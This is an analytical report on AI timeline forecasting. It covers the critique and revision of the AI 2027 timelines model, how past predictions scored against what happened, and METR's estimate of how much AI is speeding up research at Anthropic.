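Until recently, forecasters had to infer AI's research taste from its progress at other skills. At least two tests besides TasteVal now address it. For one of them, Anthropic researchers took 129 moments from real working sessions at which a colleague had gone down an unproductive path. They showed a model only the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the colleague's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

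On 127 other moments, when the person had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time, so a model that beats people where they made mistakes isn't necessarily better than they are overall. The improvement between models, from 51% to 64%, is more informative than either model's win rate. But it can't be converted into the slope that the AI Futures Model needs, because nobody knows how many standard deviations of human taste it represents. Scoring the models and several researchers of known ability on a random sample of decisions would come closer to measuring that slope.

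Preliminary results from P-Zero Research's test put Claude Opus 5 level with "expert humans" on tasks that have checkable answers, according to the AI Futures Project. If this holds for real research, taste may reach expert level before AI has taken over all coding, and the time from an Automated Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher could be short. Halstead also treated the result as a reason to expect an Automated Coder sooner. But the test covers only tasks with checkable answers, and much of taste consists of choosing questions whose value will be unclear for months.

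In April 2026, Anthropic tested the whole process by giving a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

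### Interviews and records from inside the companies

Interviews can show whether a model has the right parts, even if they don't supply values for its inputs. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, with AI first becoming very good at programming and then taking over research. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of the fifteen thought AI would generate ideas easily but have trouble telling good ones from bad.

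This supports the AI Futures Model's decision to treat coding and taste separately. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5, which is a reason to worry about models that leave either out. The interviews are less useful for estimating the size of these effects. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Field and colleagues also recruited 10 of the 25 interviewees through recommendations and personal contacts.

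Company records could supply some of the missing numbers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures, several of which correspond to inputs in the models:

| Input | Proposed measure | Effort, by the paper's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score, for both training and running models | Moderate, or less if existing data are enough |
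| Research effort, needed to estimate *r* | Number and seniority of researchers | Fairly low |
| Uplift | Trials comparing people, AI, and people working with AI | Substantial |
| Share of time spent coding | Automatic time tracking | Some new software, and privacy problems |
| Closeness to an Automated Coder | List of actions that AI may take without human approval | Fairly low |

Measuring efficiency separately for training and running models would be particularly useful, because most estimates of *r* cover only training. Chan and colleagues recommend using the measures together and sharing commercially sensitive ones only with auditors or governments.

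Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. It uses a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which was a response to forecasters' reliance on whatever is easy to measure.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that, by Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. To produce these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal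 records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation.

This is better evidence about what AI does at the company than a poll of 16 people, but it is hard to turn into a speed-up. Under Davidson's rules, fully automating 26% of research tasks would produce 1.35 to 2.5 times as much research. The actual gain could be smaller because people still supervise that 26%, or larger because Claude also helps with most of the rest. The sample has the same problem as the surveys, since by July staff may have been choosing more of the work that Claude does well. Claude also did the rating, so a change in how it judges its own contribution could look like a change in automation. Outsiders have little chance to check this, because Anthropic redacted most of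 the evidence that mattered most to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

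## What did critics find wrong with the AI 2027 timelines model, and what changed?

The AI Futures Project released the code of its AI 2027 timelines model in April 2025 and offered to pay people who found mistakes. Two critics earned $500 each. Fixing the problems they raised, and a few small ones the project found itself, moved one of the model's two main results from August 2027 to November 2029.

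### The model as published

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the arrival of the superhuman coder in two ways. The first, time-horizon extension, started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon and calculated how long the horizon would take to reach the length that a superhuman coder needs. These were Lifland's inputs:

| Input | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Current 80% horizon | 15 minutes | None |
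| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years of work | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

Jurkovic thought a horizon of 1.5 months would be enough. Lifland chose a much longer one partly because METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real work, such as poor feedback.

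Lifland gave a 45% chance that every doubling would take the same time, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. In all three cases, AI also sped up research. Lifland's median estimate was that AI sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.1 at the start and would speed it up by a factor of 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed.

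Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes 16.3 doublings. Those would take 73 months at a constant rate, or 37 months if each were 10% shorter than the last. Adding 4 months for speed and cost and subtracting 1.2 for the internal lead gives 76 and 40 months. AI's help with research cut both figures almost in half. With every input at its median, the model gave September 2028 for constant doublings and January 2027 for accelerating ones.

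Lifland put more weight on the second method, benchmarks and gaps. It began with the date when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The forecasters then estimated how many more months of progress, at the 2024 pace, separated such an AI from a superhuman coder:

| What the AI still has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
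| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests provided | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Work specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Required speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch's forecasters endorsed this method in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, but their median was 2032, compared with December 2028 for Lifland. They expected the longer tasks to be less of an obstacle than he did, and the other obstacles to be greater. Most of these estimates were intuitive because no benchmark existed to test them.

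### A curve that ignores its starting point

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model. It focused on the first method, especially the accelerating curve.

With the published medians, the horizon on this curve becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, no matter how short it starts. The table shows how long it takes to reach a ten-year horizon from three starting points, not counting any help from AI. The last column applies the correction the authors later proposed.

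| Starting horizon | Constant doublings | Accelerating, as published | Accelerating, with the first doubling adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 years | 3.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 1 second | 9.8 years | 3.5 years | 9.9 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19.5 years | 3.7 years | 162 years |

Making the AI 60 billion times worse at the start therefore delays the result by about eight months. When a Reddit user put 15 nanoseconds into the full simulation, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035.

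The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejects this objection, arguing that the ease of the next doubling should depend on what AI can already do. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling time, so that the doubling time has shrunk to 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. The last column shows that the strange result disappears with this change.

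That is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but the test also showed how much the result depended on the 10% figure, for which Lifland and Jurkovic had given no range and hardly any justification. The wait from 15 minutes to ten years is 37 months at 10%, 51 months at 5% and 28 months at 15%. Lifland added a range in an update dated May 2025 and posted to the website in June.

### Reasons to expect acceleration

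titotal found the arguments for this curve weak, and one of them backwards. A footnote in the write-up said that companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them, and treated this as a further sign of acceleration. But suppose a company finishes two models 24 months apart, and releases the first after seven months and the second after one. The public sees them only 18 months apart. If the horizon doubled three times in between, it really doubled every eight months but seems to have doubled every six. Shrinking delays make progress look faster than it is. The authors accepted this and withdrew the argument.

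titotal also objected to the far end of the curve, where the median inputs take the horizon from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks. titotal asked what could cause such a jump, since neither computing power nor data changes much in that time, and the model counts AI's help with research separately. The objection matters less for the forecast than for the shape of the curve, because Lifland's median threshold was only ten years and most runs would have stopped long before the horizon reached 1,000.

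The authors conceded that their reasoning had been underdeveloped but, contrary to titotal, concluded that 45% had been too low. In an interview for AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said he had originally thought acceleration likely, but he gave the two shapes similar weight because he saw little evidence for it and knew that others disagreed. He now puts about 90% on acceleration. He argues that an AI better than people at everything would have no finite horizon, and that very long tasks all need the same few skills, such as planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that improves at these skills would therefore improve at every long task, whereas short tasks often need separate pieces of knowledge.

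Lifland also tried to estimate the rate of acceleration without looking at what his answers implied for the model. He compared how hard it would be for AI to go from one-hour to four-hour tasks, from one week to four weeks, and from one year to four years. His answers implied that each doubling takes 7% less progress than the last between hours and weeks, and 30% less between weeks and years.

These estimates give the model a better basis than it had in April 2025, but they also support part of the criticism. Lifland expects substantial acceleration to begin at horizons of weeks to months, but the original curve accelerated from a horizon of 15 minutes. His May update allowed the acceleration to start later. titotal found this delayed version even odder, because the recent speed-up in METR's data no longer counted as evidence for it.

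### Running the model backwards

A model of steady trends should also describe the recent past, so titotal ran the equations backward in time. They implied that AI had slowed research a few years earlier, when researchers hardly used it. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The accelerating curve also fitted METR's older measurements badly.

titotal blamed an unjustified formula. The authors traced the problem to a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code took the geometric mean of the starting and final multipliers:

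√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to average only the part that AI adds, which is 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The model attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, which AI did not speed up. Overall progress at the halfway point was therefore 2.03 times the 2024 pace instead of the correct 1.43 times. With median inputs, fixing the bug lengthens the wait from about 21 months to 26 if doublings accelerate, and from about 40 months to 50 if they don't. The project estimated that the effect on the overall median was nine months.

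After the fix, the multiplier no longer fell below 1 in the past, and the accelerating curve matched the older time horizons much better. The authors called this fit lucky because they had not run the model backwards before publishing it, a check that would have revealed the bug.

The forecasters replied that a poor fit to the past is not always a fault. The constant-doubling curve used a doubling time of 4.5 months because recent progress had been faster than the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, so it was bound to miss the older points. They also thought the early measurements were unreliable because METR had used a different set of very short tasks for the oldest models. Both replies are reasonable, but neither justifies a speed-up below 1, which contradicted the forecasters' own beliefs.

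### Differences between the write-up and the code

The second method seemed to start from a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which put expert-level performance in 2026. titotal found that the simulation didn't calculate this curve and instead used date ranges the forecasters had entered themselves, with Lifland's running from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first called the description of the method a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in the write-up listed the ranges. The authors maintained that forecasters should adjust a fitted curve by judgement, but made the write-up clearer.

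The fitted curve was partly a guess, because Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0. They had written that changing this ceiling made little difference, but they had tried only ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25. They defined expert level as a score of 1.5, so with a ceiling of 1.4 AI would never have reached it. They defended the ceiling, citing METR's estimates and the scores that people had already achieved, but they basically agreed that the RE-Bench step had no point. They had been short of time, and they left the step out of the next model.

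The AI 2027 website also showed a curve that had not come from the timelines model. The graph plotted past time horizons, with the curve rising towards March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in the story. Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo later posted new AI models' results on versions of this graph as evidence for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call". titotal discovered the problem after noticing that the label described doublings that got 15% easier each time, while the model used 10%. Lifland had drawn a simplified curve because he ran out of time to extract a real one.

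The authors apologised but argued that the mistake had made their case look weaker than it was. The drawn curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so the new results would have looked even further ahead of a real run. They seem to be right about the direction of the error. But as they acknowledged, results above the curve were mainly evidence of fast growth, and only weak evidence on whether each doubling was shorter than the last.

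### Six curves through the same points

METR had only 11 measurements at the time, and many curves pass close to them. titotal drew six and worked out when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds:

| Curve | Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with AI helping research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
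| Constant growth at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration that never reaches infinity | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Constant growth at the rate since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that soon levels off | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of them. The first two have since failed, because the 80% horizon was still only several hours in late 2026. The authors liked this part of the critique and wrote that it "would have been very at home on our own blog".

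titotal thought there were too few measurements to support a model with nine or more parameters, and that even three parameters were enough to produce wildly different forecasts. The authors replied that if the model left out a factor such as AI's help with research, forecasters would have to allow for it by intuition. This is a fair defence of including the factor, but including it does not make the resulting date any better supported by data. The authors agreed that even their wide ranges somewhat understated the uncertainty.

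### How the date moved by five years

Peter Johnson, the other critic the project paid, prompted the May update. The largest change was to add diminishing returns. In the original model, permanently doubling the speed of software research made software improve twice as fast forever. Correcting this delayed the median by 13 months in the first method and 8 in the second. With the other changes included, the medians moved to February 2029 and March 2030.

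Fixing the bug behind titotal's backwards test then moved the first date from February to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, but the authors still called 2027 a serious possibility.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. With median inputs, the new model gave December 2031 for the same milestone, almost five years later than the original's accelerating case and about three years later than its constant-doubling case. The project broke down the five years approximately as follows:

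| Change | Delay | Who found the problem |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for time horizons | 1 year | The project |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years | Johnson for diminishing returns, titotal for the symptoms of the bug, the project for other optimism about early speed-ups |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year | The project, after Johnson had prompted a first revision in May |
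| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year | The project, after Johnson had prompted a first revision in May |

New data accounted for little of this change. The project attributed 0.6 years, about an eighth of the total, to 80% time horizons growing more slowly than its inputs predicted. Even that figure left out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50% success. Most of the rest came from reconsidering how AI research works, which the team could have done in April with the same evidence.

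Some of the change came from a forecast of slower growth in staff and computing power, not from correcting errors, and that forecast could turn out to be wrong. The new date was also within Lifland's original 80% range for the first method (late 2025 to 2039), so readers who took that range seriously had less reason to be surprised than those who remembered only 2027.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

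titotal had no objection to rough models as an exercise. The complaint was that this one looked rigorous, accompanied a story that reached a huge audience, and was influencing people's life decisions. A physicist, titotal wrote, would want strong theoretical reasons or a good match with existing data before acting on a model, and this one had neither. titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast, and advised people to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and to avoid any that would go badly wrong if their view of AI were mistaken.

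The AI Futures Project answered that people have to make such decisions anyway. Someone who goes to law school spends a lot of time and money now for a benefit spread over a career. People who ignore AGI are in effect assuming that it is far away, while those who avoid every long commitment are assuming that it may be close. Lifland would rather estimate, say, a 10% chance that it arrives before graduation and decide on that basis. The project wrote that the alternative to a model is "vibes", and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". It compared its work to war games about Taiwan, which can help a military prepare even though nobody expects the real war to follow the script.

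Both sides recommended plans that work across many possible futures, so they were partly arguing about which futures to include. Almost nobody should plan for AGI if extreme uncertainty means an equal chance of it arriving in each of the next thousand years, as in one of Lifland's examples, but many people should if it means taking seriously the short timelines of people at AI companies.

Outside commentators admired the critique more than its conclusion. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply on LessWrong, praises the critique's technical detail but finds titotal much more confident about the philosophy than about the timelines. The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, said that the way to get such thoughtful criticism is to post a wrong answer at length and then improve it.

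The model had less influence on the story than its prominence suggested. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines work came fairly late, and that moving the story's events by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting. The team used the forecast mainly to explain its reasoning. Kokotajlo's median was already 2027 when the team began writing in early 2024, before METR published its trend. Until December 2025, the write-up had no prominent warning that the forecast depended heavily on intuition. Lifland had hesitated to add one because outsiders might dismiss the forecast as useless, and he admitted this might be motivated reasoning.

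But modelling did change Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts, according to a record kept by the AI Futures Project. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument convinced him. Lifland moved his from 2035 in mid-2024 to 2032 that December, partly because of early versions of the model, and to 2031 when the model was published. He moved it to 2033 in July 2025 because of corrections to the model and METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down, then back to 2035 in November because of early results from the new model.

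After a year and a half of modelling, Lifland ended up with the same date he had first reached by intuition. That counts against the claim that adding a model improves on intuition, although he could now say which assumptions his date depended on, and other people could check them. His intuition also helped to correct the model, since his own forecast of 2030 had allowed for undiscovered mistakes, and the model turned out to contain some.

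### What reviewers could check

The published simulation was only about 300 lines long. Because the code was public, titotal could see that the RE-Bench dates were hard-coded and could run the speed-up equation backwards in time. Hundreds of people had commented on drafts of AI 2027, according to its authors, but the bug was still there at publication.

The code behind the graph was not in the public release, and nobody outside the project found the error in it. The AI 2027 team discovered much later that the code made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, rather than each doubling of the horizon. As a result, the curve lay at the edge of the range the model produced for a superhuman coder in March 2027. titotal had been questioning the team about the graph for weeks, so publishing a few more lines of code would probably have exposed the bug in June.

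Reviewers could also show that an argument supported the opposite conclusion or that an assumption had no support, but they could not measure how fast time horizons would grow in 2026. After publication, the authors raised their median doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6, but METR's November 2026 estimate was 3.6 months. By then, the project had moved its forecasts earlier again because of faster progress, and Lifland expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The original April 2025 forecasts may therefore prove more accurate than the corrected ones, even though they resulted partly from a bug and a failure to account for diminishing returns.

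## How well have the models predicted so far?

Nobody can score the models' main predicted dates yet, because no Automated Coder, Superhuman AI Researcher or more advanced AI has arrived. Forecasters can score predictions about earlier milestones, and AI has reached most of those sooner than they expected. *AI 2027* is an exception. It described faster progress than almost anyone was forecasting, and actual progress has so far been somewhat slower than it described.

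### AI 2027 against the calendar

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the dated, numerical predictions in their own scenario, AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives each prediction a pace, where 1 means that events kept to the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means that progress was half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 0.65.

| Prediction | In AI 2027 | In reality |
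|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising through 2025 | Only 17% of the predicted progress |

AI made only a fifth of the predicted gain on the programming benchmark. The prediction for uplift, or how much AI speeds up research, did worst, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of what uplift had been at publication. By February they thought uplift was about what they had originally believed it to be in early 2025. Time horizons grew on schedule, at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's speed, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had drawn by mistake.

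To turn a pace into a date, divide the time that each event took in the scenario by the pace:

new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) ÷ pace

In AI 2027, takeoff runs from full coding automation at about the start of 2027 to superintelligence at the end of that year.

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
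| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the 65% dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The method's bigger weakness is that most of the scenario's acceleration comes in 2027, when AI takes over research, so keeping pace with the slower early part is only weak evidence that progress will match the faster part that follows.

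By August the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Some of that rise came from dropping the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, which included the SWE-bench miss, and about computing power in late 2025. The result also depends on the method of averaging. The 65% in February was an average over categories of prediction, while a plain average over individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered the plain average a worse indicator, but the choice between the two averages changes the result about as much as six months of new evidence.

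The story itself has been only partly accurate. As predicted, AI agents were impressive but unreliable in 2025, and coding automation dominated early 2026. Chinese models were about four months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with six in the story. But by mid-2026 the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, and American companies had weaker security than in the story. The largest error was about the public, who named AI as an important issue in surveys much less often than predicted.

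AI 2027 looks much worse when judged against companies' records of their own research work. Naam makes that comparison and finds that, at 80% success, the scenario implied task lengths 111 times as long as OpenAI's data show and 114 times as long as Google's. The scenario's authors graded time horizons on METR's tasks as on schedule, so the two results suggest that AI 2027 was right about benchmarks but far too optimistic about messy work.

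Progress at less than 100% of the scenario's pace can also be as fast as the authors expected, or faster. *Introducing AI 2027*, which accompanied the scenario in April 2025, suggests treating the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, which is earlier than either Kokotajlo or Lifland was forecasting in August 2026. Kokotajlo moved his date by only one month to allow for this.

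### Most other forecasters were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions by several groups and himself. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

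| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
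| Revenue of the largest AI company | AI 2027: $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast, the median answer of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, was wrong by 28 years. Todd gave such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd identifies two mistakes in his own forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also treated each percentage point on a benchmark as if it took the same amount of improvement. Near the bottom of the scale, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

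Todd's scoring probably exaggerates how much forecasters generally underestimated AI. Progress by July can show that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low, but no one can tell that it was too high until the year is over, so underestimates show up in the record before overestimates do. His own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies may still prove too high. Forecasters also did well on the wider economy, since most expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

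Some expert groups have not shortened their forecasts much in response to their underestimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel where Todd made several of these predictions, polled experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens during the century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Underestimating progress on benchmarks doesn't prove that these dates are too late, because the question covers every such occupation. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, questions about occupations also produced much later dates than questions about tasks. But there is little reason to trust a group that mostly expected a three-hour horizon eight months too late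 over people who extrapolate the trend.

Among the older models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model came close on spending and the price of computing power but, like Cotra's, was wrong about algorithmic progress. It assumed that algorithms became about 30% more efficient each year, when the measured rate was about 200%. Crox's rerun moved the AGI date from 2043 to 2030, which shows that the equations could have produced a date that now looks reasonable. To get that date in 2023, however, a reader would have needed a better estimate of algorithmic progress.

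### The forecasts that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project has published more revisions than any other group, and it has changed its milestones as well as its dates. The table gives personal forecasts, which include the authors' adjustments to the model's output. AGI here means Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
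| April 2025 | Superhuman Coder | — | 2030 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Around the end of 2025 | AGI | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier than in April | Slightly earlier than in April |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
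| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is for a harder milestone than the Automated Coder rows above it, so timelines shortened by more than the dates alone suggest. The November forecasts also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo was therefore back near the forecast he made in April 2025, while Lifland's forecast date was several years earlier than it had been then.

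Large revisions don't by themselves show that a forecast was bad. Lifland's original range for the superhuman coder was more than a decade wide, and someone that uncertain should expect new evidence to move the date by years. The direction of a good forecaster's next revision should also be unpredictable, because the forecast should already include any foreseeable change. The revisions in 2025 moved the date later and those in 2026 moved it earlier, which is roughly consistent with that standard.

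The reasons for the revisions reflect less well on the models. The 2025 delay came mostly from rethinking and correcting the model, with little new data. The April 2026 revision relied much more on evidence, and the AI Futures Project cited METR's new task suite and results from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The August update added two new ways of setting the coding date but barely changed it. Then a single report in November led everyone to shift their forecasts by a year or more. The forecasters were learning, but their model had left them poorly prepared for the evidence, and small changes in growth rates move the forecast dates by years.

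### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In that report, published on 5 November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

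METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, AECI:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
| Growth of AECI since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
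| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

The 1.4 figure makes Anthropic's acceleration look much less dramatic. METR offered two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case some of the measured acceleration never happened. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the wider comparison is the misleading one.

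It was harder to tell how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably influenced how it began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

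Readers can't check most of this. They have a benchmark chart, and otherwise have to rely on the judgement of people who have seen more. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that it had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

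Anthropic's own account was close to METR's. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of Anthropic's August risk report gave a central estimate of the speed-up just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

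The result surprised some specialists more than others. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had already reported speed-ups of at least 1.5x and about 1.7x in its recent documentation. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15x and 1.3x for the year.

### A result the model had almost ruled out

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress due to AI alone. Applying the 80% share on a logarithmic scale gives the same number:

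2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

Kokotajlo's August forecast was the most aggressive of the three, yet it gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. That speed-up is five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027. In February, the speed-up had been the prediction furthest behind schedule. Moving from that far behind to that far ahead would have required extraordinary growth, so at least one of the two estimates is probably far off.

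How surprising the result is depends on which of METR's figures one uses. Putting the 1.4 for all developers into the same formula gives a speed-up from AI of 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives speed-ups of 1.2 to 2.4.

The project took the 1.7 and tried several ways of forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) from it and from other recent data:

| Method | SAR arrives |
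|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extension of research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Rising uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in staff's reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

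A toy model by Davidson also gives a date in 2027, but only by assuming that software progress alone can sustain an explosion. The other simple methods leave out any further acceleration from automation. The self-reports behind the last row may be too high, which would make its date too early.

Filtering is a standard way to update a simulation. The modellers keep every input distribution unchanged, discard the runs that disagree with the new observation, and take the forecast from the rest. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which helps explain why so little time is left before SAR. When the project also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than the growth in most of the previously surviving runs.

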